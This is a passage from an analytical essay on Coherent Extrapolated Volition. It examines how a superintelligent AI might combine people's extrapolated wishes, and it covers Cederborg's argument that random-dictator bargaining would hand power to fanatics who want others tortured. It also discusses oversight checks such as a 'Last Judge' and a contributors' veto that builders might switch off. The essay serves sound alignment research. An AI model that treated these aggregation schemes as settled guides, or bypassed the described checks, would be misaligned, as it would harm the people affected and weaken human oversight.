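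Baum applies the same reasoning to the past. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas, although imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger. An AI that counts only the living therefore gives extra weight to the descendants of those who won. This is a serious problem for Arbital's treatment of the dead, because murder victims can't complain about their exclusion either. An early list could let anyone killed after its date keep their vote, which would remove the incentive for new killings but not address past ones.

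The builders can't use a vote to decide who is entitled to take part in it, so Baum concludes that they have to settle these questions by some other ethical standard. He warns that they could pick a respectable rule for a bad reason. For example, a team might work out which of several defensible lists of participants would give the result it wanted, then defend that list on principle.

### How the AI weighs agreement

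Once the builders have decided who counts, the AI has to combine the volitions of people who disagree. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, agreement counts for more when many people share a wish, when they feel strongly about it, and when their wishes show little self-contradiction (muddle) or unpredictability (spread). Opposition reduces agreement, but by less if the opponents are muddled. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

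Yudkowsky doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would multiply the share of people on each side by the strength of their preference, with muddle lowering the strength. If the 60% have a strength of 1 and the 10% have a strength of 7, the scores are 60 × 1 = 60 and 10 × 7 = 70, so the minority wins as long as the other 30% don't care. In general, if the majority is N times as large as the minority, the minority wins when its preference is more than N times as strong.

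| Majority | Minority | To win, the minority must care more strongly by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 |

This protects a minority from people who are nearly indifferent, but the protection can disappear if the majority comes to care somewhat more. If the 60% care twice as much, their score rises to 120, and the minority now needs a strength of more than 12. The minority may be unable to reach that, because the AI needs a common scale for the strength of people's wishes, and without an upper limit on it, a single fanatic could outweigh everyone else. Suppose the limit is 10. A 10% minority can then never score more than 100, so a 60% majority wins once its strength passes 1.67, and a 90% majority wins once its strength passes 1.11.

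The 2004 essay also gives minorities some protection by requiring less agreement for the AI to rule out one narrow kind of future than to steer everyone into one. Suppose the AI imposes something only if support is at least twice the opposition. The 10% could then block a mild wish of the 60% if their opposition had a strength of just over 3, instead of more than 6.

However, it is not always clear which side is trying to block something. If most people want to be free to do something cruel, the minority needs the AI to stop them. A ban would prevent cruelty, which suggests that it should need less agreement, but it would also impose a rule on everyone that most people reject, which suggests that it should need more. Yudkowsky doesn't settle this. He also came to think that these rules belonged mainly in a lasting arrangement and not in the starting procedure, so a minority could not count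 on them for protection at the start.

### What a selfish majority might choose

Yudkowsky hoped that kind wishes would prevail because they add up, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's would since both loved everyone, while the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out. Some selfish wishes cancel out too, since a billion people who each want to rule the world can't agree on a ruler. But selfish people can easily agree on a rule that lets each of them do as they like, as long as the harm falls on somebody else.

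In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky supposes that after extrapolation only 20% of people would be kind, and the other 80% would be "bastards". Ordinary selfishness would stop the 80% from voting to put themselves in hell. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create innocent minds and torture them. Among the voters, only the 20% who care about fairness would lose anything by this. The 80% might also take the vote away from the 20%, or make sure that those people grew up selfish too.

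In a later version, Arbital supposes that 90% of people are selfish. They keep rights for themselves but allow one another to own artificial people as slaves and to hurt them. In the earlier case, if the 80% had only mildly wanted their freedom, the 20% could have won by caring more than four times as much. The later version rules this out by supposing that the 90% would enjoy being god-emperors so much that even a very strong objection from the other 10% would not outweigh their enjoyment.

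That is a demanding assumption. As in Putin's case, selfish people might be happy with imitation servants and admirers that feel nothing, so they would have little reason to oppose a ban on using real minds. The minority would lose only if a great many people insisted on real minds, or cared a lot that nobody could tell them what to do.

Nobody knows how many people would be selfish in this sense. Yudkowsky's 20% is a supposition, not an estimate. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his evidence for this worthless, noting that history books rarely include interviews with the less admirable half of humanity. Moret takes factory farming as evidence for pessimism, because it shows humans inflicting enormous suffering for a small benefit in taste. This is strong evidence that people can ignore victims who are unlike them, but weaker evidence about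 what they would want after reflection, when they would know more about the animals and could have equally good meat without using animals.

### Why fairness no longer settles the matter

Arbital tests the reasons for including everyone against the case of a selfish majority, and finds that they all fail. The builders can't justify including the 90% by fairness, because the result would be unfair to the artificial people. They needn't worry about losing the 90%'s support, because Arbital assumes they never had it. They can't claim to be deferring to a wiser process, because by their own standards this one isn't wiser. Giving more weight to strong preferences doesn't help either, because Arbital assumes the majority's preference is strong enough to win.

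The point about fairness is the most important. Giving slaveholders equal votes on slavery may be fair among the slaveholders, but it does nothing for the slaves. The point about support depends more on the example's details. A real project would probably rely on public roads, universities and the tolerance of voters, so it would owe something even to people who had never heard of it.

Moret proposes giving new minds a vote as soon as they exist, so that victims can vote against their own abuse. Suppose that, of 8 billion people, 6.4 billion support the right to abuse artificial minds and 1.6 billion oppose it, each with a strength of 1. The supporters lead by 4.8 billion. If each victim objects with a strength of 10, it takes more than 480 million victims to overturn that right. The proposal therefore works best against abuse on an astronomical scale, which is what Moret mainly wants to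 prevent, but it could still leave hundreds of millions of victims outvoted.

The majority might also create minds that don't object to being exploited. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent offers little protection if someone has engineered it, and that unusually compliant minds could copy themselves into an enormous exploited class. Moret recognises a related danger, that an AI trying to satisfy all the minds it expected to exist could create vast numbers that were easy to please. Moret would therefore have the AI follow only the minds that already exist. They would decide what new minds to create, and Moret expects they wouldn't let easily pleased ones take over. That is less reassuring if most of those deciding are selfish, because they might want grateful servants who can vote.

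### Writing rights into the AI

In reply to a reader who was uncomfortable with leaving basic rights to a majority, Yudkowsky considers having the builders forbid the torture of artificial minds before they switch the AI on. He says that an AI can find inalienable rights only in the minds of people who believe in them. If it enforced rights that most people would reject even after reflection, a small group would be ruling everyone else. He asks whether the reader would want to live under a right that only a small minority believed in.

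The reader replied that he only wanted people to have power over themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is also a particular way to organise the world, and that the builders would be choosing it for everybody.

Yudkowsky also doubts that he would choose the rights well. He says that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. Even if each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 3% (0.7^10). Extrapolated humanity can add a right the builders left out, but it may be unable to remove one they built in. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would adopt a bill of rights, and that most people would then say he should never have put those rights to a vote.

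This argument is persuasive against a long list but less so against a single ban on torturing minds for fun, because a mistake in that rule would probably do little harm, while leaving it out might be disastrous. The builders would still have to tell the AI which systems can suffer, and an overly broad definition might forbid something valuable. Yudkowsky's broader objection is that builders who adjust the outcome to make it come out "right" have stopped asking humanity what it wants. A builder who thinks the danger is serious enough might accept that criticism and include the ban anyway.

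### A judge with one answer

Yudkowsky prefers a check that can only stop the AI, such as one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He calls this person the "Last Judge" and would want someone tolerant and broad-minded. Arbital describes a hypothetical setup in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing besides the answer gets out.

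The judge would have to tell a terrible future from one that is merely shocking. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Opponents of slavery would be glad it had ended, but most of them would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might even wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He thinks any good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge could probably recognise a world full of tortured minds, but would find it much harder to judge a world where people took infants from their grieving parents and gave sophisticated philosophical reasons for doing so. Yudkowsky expects he would get some of these questions wrong himself.

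Using an extrapolated person as the judge might help, but *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how this could fail. The builders mean to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they make a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, so the AI extrapolates something slightly different. The resulting mind knows it did not start out as a human, so it feels it has no right to interfere with a human project and approves a future that would be terrible for Steve. Steve can't object because he doesn't understand the problem. If the builders made the same mistake when extrapolating everyone else, the judge may be unable to notice it.

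People might also remove the judge. The essay imagines sensible builders whose judge keeps saying no. They suspect a malfunction and fear a rival is about to launch something far worse, so they switch the judge off and go ahead. The essay objects to relying on a judge, not to having one, and compares this reliance to a driver's belief that a seat belt prevents every possible injury.

If the answer is no, the builders could use the remaining attempts of the three Yudkowsky allows. They might extrapolate an idealised typical human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of people as nice as the nicest 1%. These options rely increasingly on the builders' own idea of niceness and less on what living people want.

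Repeated failures should worry the builders, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the judge approves every good outcome and mistakenly approves one bad outcome in ten. If half of the builders' designs would turn out well, an approved design has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% chance of being good. If only one in fifty would turn out well, the chance is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%. Each refusal makes it more likely that the builders are bad at designing these procedures, so the judge's eventual approval is less reassuring.

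### The contributors' veto

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check for the case of the selfish majority, in which the people who contributed to the project get a veto. It has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. If any of the extrapolated people would worry about the coming check, the AI removes that worry, so that the threat of a veto can't influence what they want.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks only whether everyone's result is acceptable. They can't ask for changes. The AI also removes any thought that they might get something better by refusing, because they are supposed to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, and not whether they would prefer another. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
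3. If they refuse, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely.

Arbital describes the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who would ignore everyone else if he had the power is in a poor position to complain when others use their power to ignore him. It defends the final shutdown by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

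The veto does give the builders back some power, but less than extrapolating only them would. They can bring about everyone's volition, the fallback, or nothing, which amounts to 1.6 bits of influence, the same as three attempts would give them. The fallback would pass most of the power to kind strangers. If it completely excluded 80% of 8 billion people, a team of 1,000 would go from making up one in 8 million of the people extrapolated to one in 1.6 million.

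The choice matters more than its size in bits suggests, however, because a single no could take the vote away from most of humanity. The fallback also goes further than Yudkowsky's principle that builders may stop the AI but must not steer it. Shutting down would only withhold help, while running the fallback means acting on a filter that the builders wrote in advance, which resembles the search for wise leaders that he called taking over the world by proxy. Arbital's filter is milder, because it excludes only people judged to have complete disregard for others and doesn't rank everyone else.

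The process also depends on the contributors being kinder than the public. If 90% of people are selfish after reflection, and twelve equally weighted contributors are typical of the public, the chance that most of them are kind is only about 1 in 20,000. The contributors would probably approve the future that the veto is meant to prevent. Arbital assumes that people who sponsor such a project, or who read about it, are unusually likely to be kind. That may be true of volunteers working on CEV, but it is harder to believe of everyone who invests in a profitable AI company. Arbital would also give the largest contributors the most weight.

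Even with kind contributors, the filter may miss the people it is meant to remove. Arbital's selfish majority wants rights for humans and slavery for artificial people, so many of its members might treat other humans quite well if they had unchecked power. Whether the filter removes them depends on whether "others" includes minds that nobody has created yet. If it doesn't, the fallback could also permit slavery, and the contributors would have to refuse a second time. The AI would then shut down, which would protect the artificial people until somebody else built another AI.

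## A small group that wants to harm everyone else

A kind minority that faces a selfish majority needs some way to influence the majority. Arbital's page on CEV suggests a bargaining procedure that lets people spend most of their influence on one decision they care intensely about. In 2023 Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this procedure would give the most influence to people who want to hurt everyone else, and Yudkowsky agreed.

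### A parliament in one person's head

The procedure comes from Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a short blog post about a different problem. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct can't just choose the act that is best on average across the theories, because the theories measure value in different units and some are incompatible with averaging. For example, an act might add 5 units to total happiness but lower average happiness by 2. Someone who thinks total and average happiness are equally likely to be what matters has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss.

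Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Suppose someone is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in maximising total happiness. The parliament might decide that this person should donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

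With ordinary voting, the egoists would win every time and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, so the person never has to carry out an unpopular one. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) later formalised the idea and favoured a version that uses this kind of lottery.

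Arbital's 2016 page uses the parliament to combine people's values. Each person has a delegate, and each delegate expects that if talks fail, one randomly chosen participant will decide everything (the random-dictator baseline). This gives every minority something to bargain with, so Arbital recommends the parliament to animal-rights activists who fear the majority.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that a rule that is safe when applied to theories may be dangerous when applied to people. It would be odd for someone to half believe a theory that says another theory should suffer, but among billions of people, some certainly want others to suffer. He is mostly right, though even a parliament of one person's moral theories isn't perfectly safe. If a lapsed believer still gives a 1% probability to the view that sinners should burn forever, their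 parliament includes a delegate who wants people to suffer.

### How 1% could take the whole future

Yudkowsky explains the problem with an example in his 2023 note on Arbital's page. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone except themselves, and that for the others this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the random draw is worth

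0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would rather have nothing, so they would surrender the whole future to the 1% in return for a promise not to hurt them.

More generally, suppose the hostile group makes up a share f of the population, and everyone else values heaven at 1 and hell at −h. The draw then lowers their expected value by f(1 + h) compared with a guaranteed heaven. A harmless group of the same size, which would only use the future for its own purposes, would lower it by f. Hostility therefore multiplies a group's bargaining power by up to 1 + h.

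| Hell is this many times as bad as heaven is good | The draw is worse than nothing if the hostile share exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | About one person on Earth |

The result depends heavily on how much worse hell is. Yudkowsky thinks most people's values have "negative skew", meaning that an enemy can do far more harm than a friend can do good with the same resources. A commenter on Cederborg's essay expected this to matter less in a future full of minds designed for happiness, which might be able to enjoy life as intensely as they could suffer. But the people alive now would do the bargaining, and they probably fear torture much more than they desire any pleasure.

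The example also assumes that the 1% really want hell and would still want it after reflection, which the participants in the debate about Putin disagreed about. Yudkowsky also supposes that any of the other 99% would create a heaven for all of them, which may understate the danger. If these people valued one another's futures at only 0.6, the draw would be worth 0.594 − 1 = −0.406, and they would accept some actual harm to avoid it.

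However, the calculation gives the most the others would concede, which may be much more than they need to. Suppose the hostile group values hell at 1, other people's heaven at 0, and a future run entirely its own way but without hell at 0.5. The draw is worth 0.01 to this group, so it would settle for 2% of the future. Any split that gives it between 2% and 100% is better than the draw for both sides.

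Bargaining theory offers several ways to choose among such splits. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed. If the two groups bargain as two parties, the hostile one gets about half of the future. If everyone bargains individually and one person in every hundred is hostile, the product has 99 factors for the others to each one for the hostile group, which gets about 3%, still three times what a harmless group of its size would get. The hostile group can take everything only if it bargains much harder than everyone else or cares about little except hell. For instance, if it values a harmless future of its own at only 0.01, it won't accept anything less than the whole.

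The surrender also depends on a misunderstanding. The 99% give up the future to avoid a lottery, which would be a real danger if it were held. But in Bostrom's version the option with the most votes wins, so they would get heaven if they refused to bargain and voted for it. Extrapolated people are supposed to know whatever the AI knows, so the builders would have to hide the voting rule from them. If they learned the rule, the hostile group would lose its power, but so would every other minority.

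Yudkowsky concluded that the example was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline, which had been on the page for about seven years by then. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Lesser punishments

In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile group accepts control of the future and hurts nobody. The outcome is much worse in the original argument, from Cederborg's (2023) *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They would give up a small chance of this for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates fear the draw, so they agree to vote for the lesser punishment. Cederborg suggests this might mean creating 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed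 so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torturing those minds for 10¹⁵ years.

Heretics would accept this only if the worst punishment were vastly worse still. Let the lesser punishment be worth −L to them and the worst −M. They prefer the lesser one when

M > (L + 1 − f) / f.

M has to be roughly 100 times L if fanatics make up 1% of the population, and roughly a million times L if they make up one in a million.

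A commenter on Cederborg's essay compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which someone exploits your willingness to make sacrifices for any reduction in the risk of an enormous loss. The commenter argued that an outcome can only be so bad by any person's standards, and that the torture of 10¹⁵ minds would already be close to that limit, so heretics would rather risk the draw. Cederborg replied that 1%, or even one in a thousand, is too large a probability for this comparison, and that a superintelligence could always think of something far worse than a human could comprehend.

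He is right about the probabilities, but his other point doesn't settle the matter. The argument requires people's preferences to give worse torments proportionally more weight, and they may not, even if a superintelligence can keep inventing worse ones. But a limit on how bad things can get only protects people from the most extreme version. If −100 is the worst possible outcome, 1% of the population can still demand everything short of harm.

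Cederborg also describes milder bargains. The fanatics might punish only the heretics who refuse to convert, which would give potential victims a reason to abandon one another. Someone who wants everybody punished might give that up in exchange for more say over distant galaxies, and the crueller the punishment he gave up, the more say he would get.

In another of his examples, two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, both say they oppose suffering. Todd means it. Jeff mainly wants other people to have the correct morality, and when he learns that most of them would go on eating meat even after reflection, he wants them punished. Nobody can tell the two apart in an ordinary political argument, but the parliament would give Jeff far more power than Todd, even though it was supposed to help people like Todd.

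### Letting the majority decide

Removing the lottery would stop a tiny group of fanatics from frightening everyone else, but would still let a majority ignore the minority. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires an option to win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, their favourite option wins every one-on-one vote, and an AI that follows such a rule would carry it out. Cederborg points out that the same is true of a version by Scott Garrabrant in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, because the winning lottery always gives the majority what it wants.

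In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild wish wouldn't act on it, because oppressing half the population could start a civil war. A superintelligence could carry out the wish without loss or risk to the majority, so even a slight preference would be enough.

The logic is correct, but the example requires far more agreement than real majorities have. Suppose three people divide a cake by majority vote. Two can agree to share it and leave the third with nothing, but the third can then offer one of them a bigger slice. Every division loses to some other division, so the criterion doesn't pick a winner. In the same way, the 49% could offer two of every 51 people in the majority a better deal for switching sides. The offer fails only if the majority would rather stay united than accept. Cederborg thinks extrapolation might make united majorities more common, particularly if many people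 want to have the same values as most others.

Yudkowsky's 2004 rule, which counts strength of feeling, would do better here. The 49% would win if they cared just over 1.04 times as much as the 51%, and people facing torture would easily care that much more. But the rule needs a common scale for measuring the strength of different people's preferences.

### Putting preferences on one scale

One way to create such a scale is to adjust everyone's preferences to have the same variance, a measure of how widely a person's values for different options are spread. The AI then adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Cederborg tests this method on an imaginary man called Bob, who gives one option the highest possible value and every other option the lowest.

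Suppose there are N options. Bob's values hardly vary, so the method has to stretch them enormously to give him the same variance as everyone else. Afterwards, the gap between his favourite and any other option is about √N. For someone who spreads values evenly from worst to best, the gap between worst and best is √12, or about 3.5. If P such people all consider Bob's favourite the worst option, he can still be sure of getting it when

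√N > P√12, or N > 12P².

For 8 billion people, N has to be greater than about 7.7 × 10²⁰. Just 70 independent yes-or-no choices about how to arrange the future would produce more options than that.

Bob has to be extraordinarily fussy, though. If he doesn't care how the pebbles lie on some beach, many options will suit him equally well, and his advantage shrinks. He must accept fewer than about one in 770 billion billion options. Cederborg meets this condition by supposing that Bob wants the AI to build one exact successor and sees every other design as equally worthless. Hardly anyone is like that, and Cederborg admits that it is hard to predict what someone so unusual would want.

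A less extreme version of the problem seems more likely. Someone who would accept only one option in a million would count for as much as nearly 290 ordinary people. This number depends on how the AI counts options, since it could treat every shade of paint as a different future or ignore paint entirely. Cederborg argues that however the AI counts them, ordinary people will find many options close to the best and many close to the worst. That is probably true, but the counting method could still greatly change a fussy person's influence.

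Builders could remove Bob's advantage by giving each person's best option a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. Bob would then count for no more than anyone else, but a person who barely cares which future comes about would count as much as someone who is terrified of one of them.

Attempts to combine people's interests often run into such difficulties. Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI, noted that ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems, which appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population will violate strong moral intuitions. Builders are therefore unlikely to find a rule that nobody can fault. They can still avoid the worst rules, and giving indifferent people slightly too much influence is a much smaller mistake than giving Bob the universe.

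### Leaving nobody worse off

Another option is to keep the random draw but limit what its winner may do. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Davidad (2023) proposed a bargaining scheme based on a random dictator. When Cederborg raised his objection, Davidad explained that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be in a world without superintelligence. A fanatic who won the draw therefore could not torture anyone.

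Cederborg replied that no change would pass this test. He imagines two fanatics who disagree about who is a heretic, so that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Each thinks that improving a heretic's life makes the world worse, so any improvement in anyone's life is a loss to at least one fanatic. Both also object to the existence of an AI that leaves heretics unpunished.

This works only if the fanatics can't be bought off. Suppose the AI can create 100 units of wealth, and a fanatic gains one unit of satisfaction for each unit he receives and loses half a unit for each unit that heretics receive. If he gets 34 and the heretics get 66, he gains 34 − 33 = 1. Everyone is better off, although the fanatic gets a large share because of his hatred.

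In a large enough population, however, somebody will probably refuse every offer. If one person in a billion would do so, the chance that a population of 8 billion includes no such person is only about 1 in 3,000. Cederborg's conclusion therefore requires only a few extreme people, which makes it more plausible than his examples of Bob and the united 51%. It fails if reflection would change the mind of every such person, but that is a strong assumption about a procedure nobody has run.

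Builders might protect only some people from loss, but the outcome would then depend heavily on whom they chose. Suppose only two people have a veto: a fanatic who considers half of humanity heretics, and an altruist who wants the average life to go well. Cederborg points out that they could agree to make the heretics' lives terrible and everyone else's wonderful.

A more promising change would be to ignore any loss that consists only of resentment at someone else's happiness. The AI would then be deciding which preferences deserve to count, and Cederborg thinks that decision should partly belong to the people those preferences are about.

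### Who decides what the AI wants for Steve

Cederborg traces all these failures to one cause, which he illustrates with Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over the project. Under any of these rules, billions of other people will determine the AI's preferences about Steve, and his own vote will make almost no difference. Those preferences are what matter most to Steve, because a superintelligence that wanted to hurt him would find a way, whatever other constraints it had to respect.

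Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give Steve this influence. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They feel no more strongly about it than he does, they agree about everything else, and nobody has views about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him a say over preferences about himself will leave him as he is.

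The example is convincing within its assumptions, because Cederborg has removed everything that might make a group respect Dave's wishes. Real groups often have views about freedom, and many put individual rights into their constitutions. But under CEV, an individual's rights depend entirely on the majority's approval, which makes them weaker than rights built into the procedure.

Cederborg goes further and claims that Steve has no reason to expect such an AI to want to help rather than hurt him. He thinks launching it would be worse for Steve than extinction, on average. He compares a group to a person and the group's members to the person's cells. For example, if a man called Gregg wants to move his mind to a computer, doing what he wants might kill all his cells, and this wouldn't mean that anyone had misunderstood him. Likewise, doing what a group wants might be terrible for its members.

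The comparison is helpful but exaggerated. Gregg doesn't care about his cells for their own sake, whereas the people in Steve's group include his friends and many strangers who wish him well. Their goodwill gives him some reason for optimism even if he can't control them. But it isn't a guarantee, and he needs one much more if the rule gives extra power to people who hate him.

Cederborg proposes a modified parliament in which the AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI doing so. Everyone else would have the same protection. Under this rule, a hostile person who won the draw in Yudkowsky's example could keep the future for himself but could not create hell. The draw would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to everyone else, so they would concede at most 1% of the future, equal to the hostile group's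 share of the population.

This is a large improvement for such a short rule, but the builders would have to settle several difficult cases:

- An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, and so claim to be concerned for his well-being. More knowledge might correct the belief, but only if the extrapolation procedure works.
- Someone might want to cover the Earth with lava because it is beautiful. This preference isn't about Steve, but it would kill him.
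- People want protection from a murderer, who would not approve of being locked up. The AI could treat this as a preference about the potential victims, but then a fanatic might claim that heresy harms him too.
- The rule protects people in the extrapolation base. Minds that the AI creates later could still suffer, including minds created to hurt the people who care about them.

Cederborg acknowledges that the idea is underspecified and has many borderline cases. He considers influence over preferences about oneself necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient. He thinks the idea is mainly useful for identifying proposals that clearly lack this influence, which he believes include every version of humanity's CEV.

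### Other fallbacks and empty threats

Builders could also change what happens if talks fail. The table uses Yudkowsky's figures and the assumption that life without the AI is worth 0.3 to everyone else.

| If talks fail | Value to everyone else | Most they would concede |
|---|---|---|
| A random person decides and may create hell | −0.01 | The whole future |
| A random person decides but may not hurt others | 0.99 | 1% |
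| Nobody uses the AI | 0.3 | 70% |
| The other 99% go ahead alone | 1 | Nothing |

If every group had to agree before the AI could start, and the fallback were going without it, the hostile group could ask for up to 70% of the future without threatening anyone with hell. Harmless groups could ask for just as much, so this fallback at least doesn't reward hatred in particular. If the other 99% can go ahead alone, the hostile group has no power, but the same rule would let a united 51% go ahead without the other 49%.

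One commenter on Cederborg's essay thought the discussion ignored how powerful parties behave. A government with a strong army can compare any deal with what it could take by force, and it might even prefer to kill the minority that disagrees and negotiate with the rest. It would have little reason to join a parliament that treats it like any other participant. Cederborg agreed that governments would probably never accept this parliament now that people know about its flaw, but he worries more about proposals whose flaws nobody has noticed yet.

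Another commenter suggested excluding fanatics, who are so unpopular that few people would object, and thought true fanatics were too rare to matter much. Cederborg answered that among whoever remained, the parliament would still give the biggest bonus to the person most determined to hurt others. That is true, but the bonus could still be small. If one person in 10,000 is hostile and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would concede at most about 1% of the future. If excluding the worst people also reduced that ratio from 100 to 10, the others would concede only about 0.1%.

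A third suggestion was to design CEV so that threats don't work, since there is no point in attempting blackmail if nobody ever gives in to it. This would deter only people who threaten harm to get something else. Cederborg's fanatics want the punishment for its own sake, so they would vote for it even if they knew nobody would offer them anything. The AI would have to ignore the wish itself, as the modified parliament does.

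The same commenter proposed that no outcome should include anyone who doesn't consent to being there, and that suicide should always be possible. Cederborg replied that the fanatics would still think it immoral to let heretics escape. This doesn't fully answer the proposal, because the fanatics' disapproval wouldn't give them the power to keep people in hell. If everyone in hell could leave it by dying, and death counted as 0, the worst outcome for them would be close to 0 instead of −100. But the AI would have to prevent anyone from manipulating people into staying, and many people would consider a choice between torture and death a very poor guarantee.

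### One decent person or a bad parliament

If a procedure that includes everyone can fail this badly, extrapolating one person may be safer, depending on the person. Choosing someone by lot would make the random draw the actual procedure instead of a threat. That would be worth −0.01 to everyone who isn't hostile, which is slightly worse than surrendering the future.

Someone whom the others have good reason to trust would be a better choice. If the probability that this person would create hell is q, and the future would otherwise be a heaven for everyone, it is worth

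(1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q.

If q is 0.1%, this comes to about 0.90, far better than a parliament that surrenders everything. But a parliament in which the hostile group gets only 3% of the future is worth 0.97 to the others. The individual is better than that only if q is below about 0.03%, and few people could be that sure of a stranger. The comparison also favours the individual by assuming that one decent person's future would be as good as anyone's. Boris valued a rival's future at only 0.2, and if he valued this person's the same way, a q of 0.1% would reduce its value to about 0.1.

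A rival would do much worse in this calculation. If q is Habryka's 3% chance that Putin has an active taste for torture, Putin's future would be worth about −2 even if he were ideal in every other way. A judge who accepted these figures would therefore prefer the parliament's surrender. The judge's own extrapolated volition wouldn't put the judge in hell unless the procedure failed. This is an advantage of extrapolating oneself, but it doesn't reassure anyone else.

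If the AI extrapolates a man called Tim, the real Tim exists beforehand and can object that the result isn't what he meant. Humanity can't object in this way, because it has no single wish until someone chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. Cederborg argues that no such rule is more accurate than the others about what humanity really wants.

The builders might therefore extrapolate Tim and ask him to choose the rule. Cederborg objects that Tim would have no correct answer to discover, so his intelligence wouldn't stop him from choosing a rule that sounded reasonable but would be terrible for Steve. That objection is too pessimistic if Tim is kind, because Tim could predict each rule's results and reject any that would have Steve tortured. But then Steve's safety depends on the builders' choice of Tim and on Tim staying kind when extrapolated.

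## Giving each person a separate share of the future

Steve would not have to trust Tim, or anyone else, if other people's wishes could not affect him. An AI could divide the future into shares and let each person's extrapolated volition shape one of them, instead of combining everyone's volitions into one plan. Many disagreements would then stop mattering. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They have no conflict if there are two apples, but they may well have a conflict if there is only one.

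A similar idea appeared earlier in political philosophy. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* described a framework in which people could form many communities with different ideals. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits that framework in light of advanced AI.

### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) splits the problem of aligning an AI with humanity into three steps: learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the values are probably impossible to combine without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping that step. Each person would get a simulated universe, run by a superintelligence that keeps adjusting it to that person's extrapolated volition.

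The inhabitant could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the universe wouldn't have to be fair or free of pain. Its other characters would behave like people without experiencing anything. The inhabitant might be a software copy of a person, or a living person with robots looking after their body. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if people forgot they were in a simulation. They could visit one another's universes, or share one and accept a worse fit with their values, as long as they had a "divorce" option. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes. Even one trillion would give each of 8 billion people 125 universes.

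The proposal assumes that an AI is well aligned and can learn each person's values accurately. Learning them accurately is a large assumption by itself. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality that volunteers tried to word safely. It specifies how fast the body should heal and what to say five times to become younger, but he still considers it far from foolproof.

Yampolskiy also leaves the task of securing the physical world in which the computers run to later work. Some people might try to sabotage other people's universes, and another superintelligence would have to act as an operating system that allocates resources among the universes. Somebody would have to tell this system who gets a universe, how large it may be and what counts as sabotage. The proposal was meant to avoid collective decisions of this kind. He argues that if an AI fails, it ruins only one universe, but a failure in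 the operating system could ruin more than one.

Yampolskiy calls his solution "strictly superior" for everyone except people who want others to have less suitable universes, but that exception is too narrow. Suppose a woman wants to live with her husband, who would rather live elsewhere. Her universe can supply a perfect imitation of him and make her forget that it is one, but her extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew the facts, and she might still want the real man. Yampolskiy agrees that the effects of living in a "fake" world need study.

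Some rivals might be easier to satisfy. Putin could rule an imitation Russia and conquer an imitation Ukraine without hurting anyone, if he would accept them in place of the real countries.

### Starting together or apart

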